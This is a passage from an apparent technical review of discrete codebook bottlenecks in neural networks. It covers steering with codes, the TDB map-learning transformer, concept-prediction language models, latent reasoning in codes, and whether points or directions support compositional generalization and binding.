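The scoring was also crude. A text counted as about football if it contained a word from a short list, such as "goal", "player" or "league". For video games, the only word was "game", which a report on a football match could easily contain. A text could pass this test without making sense, and Tamkin and colleagues say the steered TinyStories texts were often incoherent. The experiment therefore shows that the codes change which words the model produces, but it doesn't measure how much steering lowers the quality of the text.

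The stronger version also departs from the point view. Eight copies of one code give it a coefficient of 8 instead of 1, so the head's output points in the code's direction and is eight times as long. This is steering along a direction with a chosen strength. Mentions of football doubled between the milder and stronger versions, but it isn't clear how much of this came from the larger coefficient, because the stronger version also removed everything else those heads would have contributed.

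Swapping codes still involves a choice of strength, between one copy and eight, and on WikiText the best results depended on that choice. This weakens the milder version's claim that swapping codes is more practical because there is no strength to choose. Comparing codes with ordinary steering vectors in the original model would show whether codes give better control or only make it easier to find something to steer with.

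### Later and larger models

The published version of the codebook work appeared in 2024, and its largest model still had 410 million parameters. Nobody appears to have independently replicated its language-model results or retrained a larger language model with codebooks of this kind. Later codebook researchers have mostly left the network's weights unchanged. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) fits codes to the activations of frozen models, and *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) and *TRACE* (2026) also learn codebooks from existing models.

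In one follow-up, *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues kept the idea of changing the network. They object that codebooks slow the model down and change its architecture, and that the evidence for their interpretability is mainly qualitative. They trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on TinyStories, adding gates that let through only the *k* most relevant neurons or attention units. Training minimised the sum of the losses with and without the gates, so the researchers could remove the gates afterwards and keep an ordinary transformer.

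The resulting model used fewer connections for a test task, and its neurons were more specialised. Surprisingly, its activations were less sparse overall. Neurons that passed a gate could still be active to any degree, so the experiment supports selective activation more than the idea that features are points.

Larger interpretable models have been built without codebooks. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, make a model's predictions pass through a module of concepts that people can understand. They report that this adds a small, constant overhead and doesn't reduce performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a related model, Steerling, with more than 100,000 concepts. These models show that a large network can have interpretable parts built in.

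The closest thing to a large codebook transformer was built for a different purpose, to save memory. *Transformer-FSQ* (Szecsenyi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts discrete bottlenecks into frozen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These models normally store keys and values for every token, which their attention heads later use to find and fetch information. *Transformer-FSQ* instead projects the residual stream onto a limited number of coordinates, rounds each coordinate to one of 16 levels and stores only the levels. Newly trained weights then turn the levels back into keys and values.

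At 32-fold compression, the 8-billion-parameter model stores 1,024 bits per token in each layer, less than the 1,456 bits that the WikiText model's attention codebooks can pass on. It also generates text about as fast as the original, because it has no codebook to search. At compression ratios from 12 to 97.5, the method retrieved information from long texts more accurately than the other methods the researchers tested.

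The format still represents degrees, however. Level 8 lies between levels 7 and 9, so each coordinate works like a direction with a rounded strength. The codes in a codebook have no such order. Szecsenyi and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a frozen network can still work with a narrow, discrete bottleneck, and that the collapse to 28.35% had more to do with the format of the codes or how they were fitted. The comparison is loose, because the new weights were trained to predict text and the tests measured retrieval.

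## Discrete bottlenecks that learn maps and predict concepts

Tamkin and colleagues put codes into a language model to make it easier to understand, which usually made its text predictions slightly worse. Other researchers use codes to give a network a new ability or to make it learn faster. These goals make it easier to see whether the codes are useful, but the researchers don't always check what the codes mean.

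### A room with four colours

In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024), Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers on random walks through a room of 15 by 20 squares. Each square has one of four colours, so on average 75 squares share each colour, and the walker sees only the colour of the square it is on. A patch of 4 by 4 squares also appears twice, and a walker inside one copy can't tell which copy it is in without leaving.

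The transformer receives the colours and moves in order and learns to predict the next colour. It never receives coordinates, a floor plan, or the information that move 1 means "up". To predict well, it has to infer the walker's position from the history, as fewer and fewer squares remain consistent with the colours so far.

Dedieu and colleagues call their network TDB, for "transformer with discrete bottleneck". At each square, it does the following:

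1. A four-layer transformer reads the walk so far and produces a vector of 256 numbers. It has not yet received the next move.
2. The network replaces this vector with the nearest of 1,000 codes, measured by ordinary distance.
3. A small additional network takes the code and the next move, and predicts the next colour.

In the codebook transformers, the residual stream carries information past each codebook. In TDB, the codebook comes after the last transformer layer and nothing bypasses it, so each prediction depends on a single code and the next move. One code from 1,000 carries at most 10 bits. Numbering the 300 squares takes just over 8 bits, so a code can identify the walker's position but can hold very little of the route. The network selects the code before it receives the next move, so the same code has to give the right prediction for each of the four moves.

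### From codes to a map

After training, the researchers run the network on the walks and count how often each move leads from one code to another. Suppose move 1 leads from code 17 to code 42 in 900 cases and to code 305 in three. The researchers then draw an arrow from 17 to 42 on the map and discard the rare transition as noise. They also merge nodes with the same neighbours, and assign each discarded code to the remaining code with the most similar transitions. A standard shortest-path program, rather than the transformer, then plans routes on the resulting graph.

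In each test problem, the researchers took a new walk of 400 squares and asked for the shortest route from the 50th square to the 350th. The walker's own 300 moves between those squares are always a valid route, which Dedieu and colleagues call the fallback path. The best route takes about 11 moves on average. The table gives averages over ten rooms, and the last column covers only the problems in which the model found a route shorter than the fallback path.

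| Model | Next colour correct | Beat the fallback path | Path length relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 99.00% | 29.53% | 16.82 |
| TDB, predicting one step ahead | 98.94% | 6.61% | 1.00 |
| TDB, predicting three steps ahead | 99.06% | 99.55% | 1.00 |
| TDB, also predicting its next code | 98.74% | 99.20% | 1.00 |

The map can also be used for requests that were not used in training. When the researchers asked for routes that avoided a randomly chosen colour where possible, the three-step version still beat the fallback path in 99.55% of problems. The average route grew from 10.7 to 13.1 moves.

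### Why one step ahead is not enough

The one-step version predicts colours as well as the others, but its map is almost useless. If two squares have the same colours above, below, left and right of them, one code gives the right predictions for both, so nothing in training pushes the model to use different codes. The map then merges the two squares into one place with the connections of both. The solver uses this place as a shortcut between distant parts of the room, and the route fails when the walker tries it.

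Such coincidences are common with four colours, because the 300 squares have only 256 possible combinations of neighbouring colours. Ignoring the walls, if the colours were random, about 69% of squares would have the same combination as at least one other square. This fits the finding that a one-step version with four codebooks solved only very easy problems, with shortest routes of about two moves.

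With 12 colours, there are 20,736 combinations, so chance matches are rare and most of the confusion comes from the repeated patch. In this setting, the one-step version with four codebooks beat the fallback path in 59% of problems. The three-step version beat it in 99.75%, even though its maps were further from the true rooms by a standard measure of how much two graphs differ. In the room that Dedieu and colleagues illustrate, the map had only four merged places. A map can be almost entirely correct and still be bad for planning, because the solver favours routes that errors make look shorter.

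Predicting three steps ahead mostly solves the problem. The code then has to determine the colours of all 25 squares within three moves, and three moves are enough to leave the repeated patch from any square in it. The other solution is to have the network predict both the colour of the next square and the code it will select there. Two squares with identical surroundings then need different codes if their neighbours have different codes, so a distinction at the edge of the patch can spread inwards.

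### What the codes add beyond the solver

The comparison between 99.55% and 29.53% is less informative than it looks, because the two networks also used different planning methods. Dedieu and colleagues had the plain transformer simulate 100 random walks of 300 moves, without extracting a map from it or giving it a solver. They then looked for points where the predicted colour matched the destination's. To check whether such a point was the destination, they tested whether the transformer could continue from there and correctly predict the last 50 colours of the real walk.

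This check worked fairly well, raising the share of valid paths among the proposals from 0.8% to 39%. But random walks rarely take a direct route, so paths 17 times too long reflect the search method more than what the transformer has learned. Trying every sequence of 11 moves would take about four million attempts. The plain transformer had one advantage, because the researchers could keep the shortest valid path from several proposals, while TDB could propose only one.

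A fairer test would train the plain transformer to predict three steps ahead, group its activation vectors with k-means, count the transitions between groups and give the resulting map to the same solver. If that worked, the codes would be convenient but not the source of the ability. The one-step version had codes, a map and a solver but still did worse than the random search, so what the network has to predict matters at least as much as those three parts.

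I would still expect codes to help.

A plain transformer can give the same square different activation vectors depending on the route, because nothing discourages it from storing extra history. A code can hold almost no information about the route, so different routes to a square tend to produce the same code, which makes it possible to count transitions.

However, the match between codes and places is imperfect. Many codes are rarely active, and only early in a walk, when the position is still uncertain. They seem to represent states of uncertainty rather than particular squares. The clean-up steps sometimes assign these codes to the wrong place. Around the 20th observation, the estimated position jumps to a non-adjacent square about 5% of the time, but this later falls below 1%.

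A single codebook can also be hard to train. In simulated 3D rooms, versions with one codebook failed to learn, beating the fallback path in under 3% of problems. The three-step version with four parallel codebooks beat it in 99.95% of problems, although the four codebooks stored largely the same information.

### Five hidden sources of text

Dedieu and colleagues also tested TDB on GINC, an artificial text dataset. Five random processes, called concepts, generate the text. They share a vocabulary but differ in which tokens are likely to follow which. Each training document uses only one process, so a model that identifies the process can predict the text better.

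The researchers built a map from the codes of a version that predicted five tokens ahead. The map had five clusters, each made up of codes that were mostly active for one process. The network wasn't given the number of processes during training. The separation is meaningful because a document never switches process. If the codes hadn't tracked the process, the transitions would have connected the clusters.

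The evidence, though, is a picture in which each code is coloured by its most frequent process. A code that is active for one process 60% of the time would get the same colour as one at 98%, and the researchers don't report a score for how consistent the codes are. Each concept also corresponds to a cluster of codes, so this result doesn't show that a single code can represent a concept.

TDB predicted better than the plain transformer when it had enough context, but worse when it had very little. With 64 ten-token examples in the prompt, the five-step version was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the transformer. With only the first two tokens of a single example, it was right 28.4% of the time, compared with 50.2%. TDB may do worse with little context because a single code represents a range of possibilities poorly.

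The plain transformer was trained to predict only one token ahead, which could explain some of TDB's advantage. But Dedieu and colleagues report that a one-step version of TDB with four codebooks also beat it at every example length, so predicting further ahead can't be the whole explanation.

### Predicting the next concept

A language model can also predict codes. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, February 2026) introduced ConceptLM, which predicts "concepts" as well as tokens. A concept is the average of the model's activation vectors for four consecutive tokens. The model cuts this average into segments, each with its own codebook of 64 codes. A module of two transformer layers uses the concepts so far to predict the next one. The model then adds this prediction to the activation vectors it uses to predict the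 upcoming tokens.

For each segment, ConceptLM's module gives every code in its codebooks a weight and passes on the weighted sum, so it never has to choose a single code. With the four codes from the earlier example of vector quantization, weights of 0.5 on B = (4, 1) and C = (1, 4) would give (2.5, 2.5), which isn't a code. The training target is also the continuous average rather than its nearest code. The codes limit which vectors the module can predict, but their continuous weights make the format closer to the direction view than to the point view.

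Liu and colleagues compared ConceptLM with ordinary models and with ContextLM, an earlier model that also works on groups of tokens but has no codebook. The table shows average accuracy on nine tasks.

| Model | GPT-2 design, 1.5 billion parameters | Pythia design, 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.9% | 47.5% |
| Ordinary model with two more layers | 43.5% | – |
| ContextLM, no codebook | 45.0% | 48.2% |
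| ConceptLM | 45.1% | 48.3% |

Almost all of the improvement in accuracy is therefore available without a codebook. Varying the number of codes per codebook from 8 to 256 also changed average accuracy by at most 0.4 points in a smaller model. When Liu and colleagues added the method to an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model averaged 47.6% on four tests, versus 47.5% after equal training without concepts.

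Liu and colleagues measured how often the model uses each code and found that it uses nearly all of them, but they didn't test what the codes mean. The codebooks are large enough that the codes don't have to represent anything abstract. One code from each of 12 segments can carry 72 bits in total, while four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 need only about 62, so the codes could in principle encode the exact tokens.

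### Concept prediction at a larger scale

In *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (September 2026), Cao, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to a model with 8.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. They started from the design of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, and placed an eight-layer concept module in the middle. Each concept has 32 segments with 128 codes each. The module again passes on a weighted sum of codes, but extra connections also carry its continuous activations directly to the later layers, so the codes aren't a bottleneck.

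The model reached OLMo-3-7B's final training loss after 51.3% of the tokens. Its average benchmark score was 49.0 after the main training stage, compared with 46.6 for OLMo-3-7B. After a second stage, the lead shrank to 0.6 points, and the model did slightly worse on programming tasks.

The concept model is also larger, with 40 layers to OLMo's 32. In a test on the first 200 billion tokens, it learned about as well as an ordinary 40-layer model while using 15% less computation. It did clearly better than an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation.

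Several changes contributed to this gain. The extra connections alone reduced the loss by 0.032 in a version with about a billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, the concept model's loss was only 0.010 lower than that of an ordinary model with the same connections. These figures come from different model sizes and averaging periods, but they suggest that concept prediction accounts for a modest part of the improvement. Cao and colleagues didn't test a version that predicted concepts without codebooks, so the contribution of the codes is unknown.

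The concept pathway did prove useful for adapting the model. Retraining only the codebooks and the parts that assign weights to codes, 17 million parameters, raised the average score on two mathematics tests from 30.6 to 34.8. LoRA, a standard method that adds a small set of parameters and trains them, reached 33.7 with the same number of trainable parameters. On a test of factual knowledge, however, the codebook method gained only about half as much as LoRA.

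This is weaker evidence for the codes than it seems, because the model's dimensions imply that the codes make up only about 0.5 million of the 17 million parameters and the rest determine how much weight each code gets. The researchers therefore mostly retrained how the model mixes its codes. As with ConceptLM, nobody has shown that the individual codes have meanings people can understand.

### Reasoning in codes

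Language models solve math problems better when they write out their reasoning, but this takes time. Latent reasoning replaces the written steps with a few internal vectors. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced those vectors with codes. Their model has to choose one code at each step, unlike the two concept models.

To learn the codes, the researchers turned written solutions into images of text and used an image-reading model to compress each image into a short series of vectors. They replaced each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codes and trained a decoder to recover the written solution from the codes. They added the codes to a language model's vocabulary and trained the model to produce a series of codes before each answer.

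In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for correct answers and a further reward if a separate model reached the correct answer from the question and the decoded text. The table shows Qwen3-4B's averages over four sets of arithmetic problems. CoLaR is the best of the methods with continuous vectors in this comparison.

| Form of reasoning | Accuracy | Average reasoning length |
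|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 0 |
| Continuous vectors (CoLaR) | 47.3% | 31.8 |
| Codes | 62.9% | 5.4 |
| Written text | 79.2% | 105.1 |

The codes did much better than the continuous vectors, even though 5.4 codes carry at most about 72 bits. But the continuous method did no better than answering immediately, so it was a weak baseline. On a related model that also handles images, a stronger continuous method reached 55.4%, compared with 57.3% for codes before reinforcement learning, the final training stage, and 63.2% after it. Much of the advantage there came from that stage. Chang and colleagues argue that discrete steps make reinforcement learning easier, which would be a practical benefit even if codes were no better than vectors at representing anything.

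Information can also pass between steps without going through the codes because, as in any transformer, attention heads can read continuous information from earlier positions, including those of earlier codes.

The evidence that people can interpret the codes consists of selected examples of decoded text. In one, the question is how many slices each of two people gets from nine pizzas with ten slices each. The decoder correctly produces 10 × 9 = 90 and 90 / 2 = 45, but describes the result as 45 people at a party. Despite this mistake, the decoder probably got the numbers from the codes, because it never receives the question.

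In another example, the decoded reasoning doesn't lead to the model's answer. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, and the question is how long it takes to make money. The model correctly answers one year, but the decoded text multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12. Chang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to noise in the decoding. The model may also have found the answer without relying on the reasoning in its codes, in which case the decoded text would be a misleading explanation.

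Forcing the model to stop after four codes lowered its average accuracy by 12.4 points, so the later steps matter. But stopping early also removes computation, so the drop doesn't show that the decoded meaning of those steps matters. A better test would replace the codes for one calculation with those for another and see whether the answer changed to match, as Tamkin and colleagues did with the states of their artificial language.

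## Whether points or directions combine better

No training set contains every combination of properties a network will meet. Compositional generalization is a network's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly, just as someone who has seen red things and triangles can recognise a red triangle at first sight. It depends on composition, which means representing a whole by combining representations of its parts.

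### Nine codes or six

Suppose a layer has to represent objects in three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). If only one code can be active at a time, the layer needs nine codes, one for each combination. If two can be active at once, six are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape. In general, for *n* properties with *m* possible values each, the layer needs *m*ⁿ codes if only one can be active, but *n* × *m* are enough if *n* can be active at once. For ten properties with four values each, that is 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 codes compared with 40.

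Combinations missing from training matter even more. If training included no green triangles, a layer with a single code for each combination has no code for them and will probably select the one for a green circle or a red triangle. A layer with six codes already has one for green and one for triangle, and later layers have been trained on both.

This helps only if the later layers also treat colour and shape separately. Suppose they score each object by adding a contribution from its colour and one from its shape. If red circles score 5, red squares 7 and blue circles 4, then blue squares must score 4 + 7 − 5 = 6, even if none appeared in training. Five combinations are enough to determine all nine scores, as long as they connect all the colours and shapes. But if every red object in training is a circle, every blue one a square and every green one a triangle, the training data can't separate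 the effect of colour from the effect of shape. A later layer with enough capacity could also memorise a separate answer for each pair of codes.

Sets and products of points compose, although a single point doesn't. A layer that adds any two of the six codes can produce 15 sums, including "red and green" and "circle and square". Product quantization, which picks one code from each segment, produces exactly the nine objects. Product quantization suits properties whose values exclude each other, but choosing any two codes can also represent an object that is partly red and partly green.

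Points that each represent one combination of colour and shape can appear to compose if training happens to place them in a grid. With a red circle at (1, 1), a red square at (1, 2), a blue circle at (2, 1) and a blue square at (2, 2), a later neuron can read the colour from the horizontal coordinate and ignore the shape. But in that case, the directions along which the points line up make the composition possible.

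### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to separate two ideas that researchers often run together when they say that a network spreads a concept over many neurons. The examples come from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, and every neuron in them is either on or off. For the nine objects above, the options are:

| What each neuron stands for | Neurons needed | Neurons on per object |
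|---|---|---|
| One combination, such as "red circle" | 9 | 1 |
| One colour or one shape | 6 | 2 |
| Nothing in particular: each object has an arbitrary pattern | 4 | varies |

Four neurons are enough for the arbitrary patterns because they can form 2⁴ = 16 of them. Olah argues that the six-neuron code uses composition and the four-neuron code uses superposition, which are different strategies that compete for the same space, so the table is not a scale from less to more spread out. Four on-or-off neurons can represent four features that combine freely, which uses all 16 patterns. They can instead represent 16 items, but only if no two of them occur together.

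The arbitrary patterns are compact, but a single later neuron generally can't pick out all the red objects, because their patterns have nothing in common. The two strategies can be mixed when few features occur at once. For example, an object has only one colour, so colours can share one set of neurons, with neurons A and B together meaning green, while shapes share a different set.

The nine-neuron code uses more neurons, but it lets a single later neuron respond to red circles and blue squares and not to red squares or blue circles. That neuron only needs positive weights for the two combinations it should detect. No single neuron can do this with the six-neuron code. To respond to red circles and blue squares, its weights for red and circle would have to add up to more than its threshold, and so would its weights for blue and square, so all four would total more than twice the threshold.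 But to not respond to red squares or blue circles, its weights for each of those pairs would have to add up to no more than the threshold, so the same four weights would total at most twice the threshold. Both can't be true, so the network needs an extra layer to detect the pairs first.

A codebook with *k* = 1 and more codes than dimensions has superposition without composition. Raising *k* allows composition but loosens the bottleneck. The neurons in these examples are all either on or off, so composition doesn't require features that vary in degree.

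### What codes offer

A code contributes the same vector wherever it is active. If the code for red is (1, 0), a later neuron that learned to respond to red circles gets the same contribution from that code when the input is a red triangle. With directions, the contribution can vary. Red might have a strength of 0.7 on circles and 1.3 on triangles, or the network might use different directions for red in different contexts.

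Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, found that ordinary networks often use different directions for the same change of concept in different settings. They studied 46 vision models and ten changes, including from two to three and from clean to dirty. For the change from two to three, the settings were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each setting, they paired images of two with similar images of three, subtracted one activation vector from the other and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. Across all the concepts, the differences within a setting agreed better than chance in 99.1% of tests, but the direction found in one setting matched the differences in another in only 52.2%.

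In one model trained on labelled images, 8 of the 12 comparisons between settings showed no shared direction from two to three. In a CLIP model, which learns from images and their captions, all 12 showed one, although the average cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29. A continuous network can therefore learn separate versions of the same concept. Codes might not prevent this, because a large codebook could hold one code for three fingers and another for the digit 3. Models with more consistent directions within settings also tended to have more consistent directions across them, so better training may solve the problem without codes.

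Quantization also removes small errors. Suppose the codes for red and green are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each of ten layers adds an error of (−0.05, 0.05) to the vector for a red object. If nothing corrects these errors, the vector ends up at (0.5, 0.5), halfway to green. With a codebook after every layer, the first error moves the vector to (0.95, 0.05), but the codebook replaces it with the nearest code, (1, 0), so the next layer starts without the error.

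Quantization erases disturbances that stay within a cell, but it greatly enlarges some of those that cross the border between two codes. For example, a reddish object at (0.6, 0.4) is quantized to red, but a shift of (−0.15, 0.15) moves it to (0.45, 0.55), which is quantized to green. The shift has a length of 0.21, while the output moves by 1.41.

Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, give a mathematical version of the argument. Their theorems limit how far an average measured on *n* examples, such as a network's error, can be from the true average. If a codebook layer cuts its vector into *G* segments and chooses one of *L* codes for each, then with probability 1 − *δ* the gap is at most

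√((*G* ln *L* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

times the largest value the measured quantity can take. For a continuous vector of *m* numbers, *m* ln(4√(*nm*)) replaces *G* ln *L*, and there is an additional term for sensitivity to noise. With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and a vector of 100 numbers, the limit is about 0.20 plus the noise term. With ten segments and 30 codes, it is about 0.04.

The calculation makes it plausible that codes help a network learn from limited data, but both figures are upper limits, so the real gap for a continuous network could be much smaller. The theorems also assume that test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Testing on a green triangle when none occurred in training breaks this assumption, so the theorems don't show that codes help with new combinations.

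Codes also make it easy to exchange parts. Replacing the code for red with the code for blue turns the vector for a red circle into exactly the vector the layer would produce for a blue circle. With directions, subtracting red at strength 1 from an object whose red has strength 0.7 leaves a strength of −0.3, which later layers may never have received. The exchange works just as well with directions if one measures the strength first, so the difference is more about convenience than about what the network can represent.

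The last argument is that a small shared vocabulary forces a network to reuse its parts. Liu and colleagues compare this to human language, where people with different experiences of cats can still communicate because they share the word "cat". The argument applies only when codes are scarce, because a layer with six codes cannot memorise nine objects separately, but a layer with 10,000 codes can.

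Even having few codes doesn't ensure that each one stands for a sensible part of the object, such as its colour or shape. With two segments of three codes each, a network can assign the nine objects to the nine pairs of codes in 362,880 ways. Only 72 of these, or one in 5,040, use one segment for colour and the other for shape. All 362,880 identify the object equally well, so something else in training has to favour the orderly assignments, such as a limit on how complicated the layers that read the codes can be.

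### What directions offer

Directions combine by addition, so a layer can represent a red circle as the sum of a red vector and a circle vector. Six directions are enough to represent the nine objects, just as six codes are, so the counting argument is a reason to combine parts instead of storing whole objects, but it doesn't favour points over directions. Directions can also represent objects that fall between the familiar ones. Olah gives the example of a purple square with rounded corners, which the code with arbitrary patterns generally can't represent.

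Properties that combine freely can also have separate subspaces, which are groups of directions that don't affect one another. Suppose the first two of four coordinates hold the colour and the last two hold the shape. A later neuron that detects red can use the weights (1, 0, 0, 0). Because the weights for shape are zero, its output is the same for every shape, including shapes that were never red in the training data.

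Composition favours separate subspaces, and a yes-or-no decision picks out one direction within a subspace. Together, these are probably the best theoretical reason to expect directions in a network that composes concepts. If later layers never had to make a yes-or-no decision about colour, colour could occupy a region of several dimensions in which no single direction was special.

Product quantization relies on the same separation. The codes in each segment are points, but the segments are subspaces, and the points can combine because the segments are kept apart. The version of the point view that combines best therefore includes part of the direction view.

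### Which colour goes with which shape

When a single vector has to describe two objects, neither format records which features belong to which object. A scene with a red square and a blue circle gives the sum red + square + blue + circle. A scene with a red circle and a blue square gives the same sum, because order doesn't affect a sum. Codes have the same problem, since both scenes activate the same four codes. This is called the binding problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys possible solutions and traces the dispute back at least to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in expressing such relations.

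A codebook with one code per combination can distinguish the two scenes. With *k* = 2, it represents the first as "red square" plus "blue circle" and the second as "red circle" plus "blue square". This kind of code is the best at recording which properties belong together, even though it handles new combinations worst.

If features are directions, a layer could in principle use their strengths to show which color goes with which shape. It could represent the first scene as 2 red + 2 square + 1 blue + 1 circle, and the second as 2 red + 2 circle + 1 blue + 1 square. But the strengths would then no longer show how red or how square something is.

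A more general solution is to give each object its own slot. Let the four coordinates of a vector stand for red, blue, square and circle. A red square is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1, 1, 1), the same as for a red circle and a blue square. If the layer has eight coordinates and writes the first object into the first four and the second object into the last four, the two scenes become (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0). In general, the layer multiplies the two objects' vectors *x* and *y* by different matrices *A* and *B* and passes on *Ax* + *By*.

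Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the slots need not occupy separate coordinates. If *A* and *B* are random rotations, the two objects can share the same space, though doubling the number of features increases interference. Attention layers do something similar, since each head applies its own transformation to the information it retrieves before adding it to the residual stream. However, the transformations in a real network may not keep the slots as separate.

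Slots undermine one of the main arguments for codes, that a concept looks identical in every context, because red now has one vector in the first slot and another in the second. A codebook would then need two codes for red. A sparse autoencoder would find two directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo" features because they duplicate a concept. They suspect that echoes also interfere with steering. If a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one, a probe trained on the last word of a prompt might find the echo of toxicity from the word before. Removing that echo would leave the original toxicity direction untouched, and the original may matter more for what the model writes next.

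Another solution multiplies the vectors instead of adding them. If red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), square is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1), the outer product of a colour and a shape is a 2 × 2 table with a 1 in the cell for that pair. The table for a red square and a blue circle has its 1s on one diagonal, and the table for a red circle and a blue square has them on the other. Multiplying the first table by the vector for square gives back red. In this example, the table is the same as the code with one neuron per combination, and it also needs *n*² numbers for vectors of length *n*. Practical versions compress the table, which introduces some errors.

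Binding can also work with vectors that contain only zeros and ones. To bind 1100 to 1010, we shift the second vector one place to the right, which gives 0101, and mark the places where it differs from the first, which gives 1001. Swapping the original vectors gives 1100 instead, so the method preserves order. Marking where 1001 differs from 0101 recovers the original 1100. This method suits features that are either on or off, but it needs extremely long vectors, and the bound vector may not resemble either of its parts.

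Transformers may not need any of these methods for ordinary text, because they have a separate vector for each token. In "a red square and a blue circle", the network can record red at the token "square" and blue at "circle". It still has to link information from different tokens, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence for two ways of doing so. One token's vector can include another token's position, like a pointer in a computer program, or the two tokens can carry matching labels. A label only has to differ from the other labels in the same text, so it may mean nothing outside that text. Such labels would be hard to interpret as codes or as directions.

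It isn't clear how much real networks use the multiplicative methods. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study of CLIP with largely negative results and some positive signs in recurrent networks. Either way, the binding problem gives no reason to prefer points or directions, because every solution for one has a counterpart for the other.

### Discrete messages between modules

Tamkin and colleagues did not test compositional generalization. Composition would hardly have helped in their artificial language, because each state's successors are random. Learning what follows other states containing a 4 or a 0 doesn't help predict what follows 40. In the language models, they steered towards one topic at a time. Activating the codes for football and songs together would have been a simple first test of whether codes combine.

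Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to show that codes improve generalization. They put one shared codebook between the parts of a network, so that each part can compute with continuous numbers but has to send its results as codes. In a transformer, the codes replace the output of attention in the last two layers. In a graph network, which has one node per object, they replace the sum of the messages each node receives.

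The transformers answered questions about pictures of coloured shapes. The table shows their accuracy with continuous messages and with messages cut into 1, 8 or 16 segments.

| Objects involved in the question | Continuous | 1 segment | 8 segments | 16 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97.75% | 98.50% | 98.75% | 98.00% |
| Two | 76.00% | 80.50% | 88.00% | 84.00% |
| Three | 57.25% | 58.50% | 62.67% | 61.33% |

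Codes helped most with questions that require the network to relate objects. Eight segments did better than one, as expected from the counting argument, but the results with one segment varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain. The researchers report these results as a gain in accuracy and don't describe the questions as combinations withheld from training.

They tested generalization with graph networks that predict how objects will move. After training on scenes with five objects, the networks with codes did better than ordinary ones on scenes with two or three. They also did better when the balls in a physics simulation changed size. In eight Atari games, where the test began from different frames, the networks with codes scored higher in every game. The paper reports six of these gains as statistically significant, but by its own figures only five meet the usual 5%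 threshold. The largest gain was in *Pong*, where the score rose from 0.14 to 0.30.

These tests show that codes can help a network cope with unfamiliar conditions. But fewer objects, bigger balls and later frames are not new combinations of familiar properties, so the evidence for composition is indirect. The tests also compared codes with unrestricted continuous messages, so the benefit could come from limiting how much information passes between the parts instead of from the discrete format. Continuous messages with the same limited capacity would have been a better comparison.

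The position of the codebook mattered a great deal. In a recurrent network that had to add up numbers, quantizing the inputs or the memory updates worked better than using no codes, but much worse than quantizing the messages. In the graph networks, quantizing the messages before the nodes added them up worked clearly worse than quantizing the sum. Codes seem to help where separate parts need a common vocabulary, and Liu and colleagues say the method helps less when a network's parts don't specialise.

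In a follow-up, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022), the network chooses between several codebooks for each message, and training penalises it for choosing one with a large capacity. The idea is that a scene with many objects needs a more detailed description than a simple one. An adaptive version beat the fixed codebook in seven of eight tasks.

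But the fixed codebook beat continuous messages in only five of the eight, and some of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. In the game *BankHeist*, the fixed codebook scored 0.371 and continuous messages scored 0.397, reversing one of the clearest gains in the earlier paper. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, continuous messages scored 0.152 and the adaptive versions scored less than 0.06. Liu and colleagues also found that adding a continuous option to the set of codebooks improved some tasks. Whether a discrete message helps seems to depend on the task, and sometimes on the individual input.

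### Whether parallel codebooks divide the work

Product quantization composes well only if each segment represents a different property. Researchers call a representation that separates properties this way disentangled. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) proposes using quantization to learn such representations. The idea is attractive because a coordinate with only a few possible values has to reuse each one for many inputs, which is simplest for later layers if each value always means the same thing. Quantization allows such consistent meanings but does not require them, as in the example of the 362,880 assignments of coloured shapes.

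The map-learning transformer TDB shows that parallel codebooks can encode redundant information. Dedieu and colleagues gave one version four parallel codebooks of 1,000 codes each, then trained a simple classifier to predict the code chosen from one codebook, given the codes chosen from the other three. They estimated that the classifier would be right 0.20% of the time if the codebooks were independent, but it was right 84.99% of the time. Its accuracy was 99.06% in simulated 3D rooms and 94.02% in small rooms that the network had never seen.

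This redundancy sped up training. The network with four codebooks needed about 4,000 steps to reach 98% accuracy on the training data, compared with 8,300 for the network with one. But the extra codebooks served as backups rather than representing separate properties.

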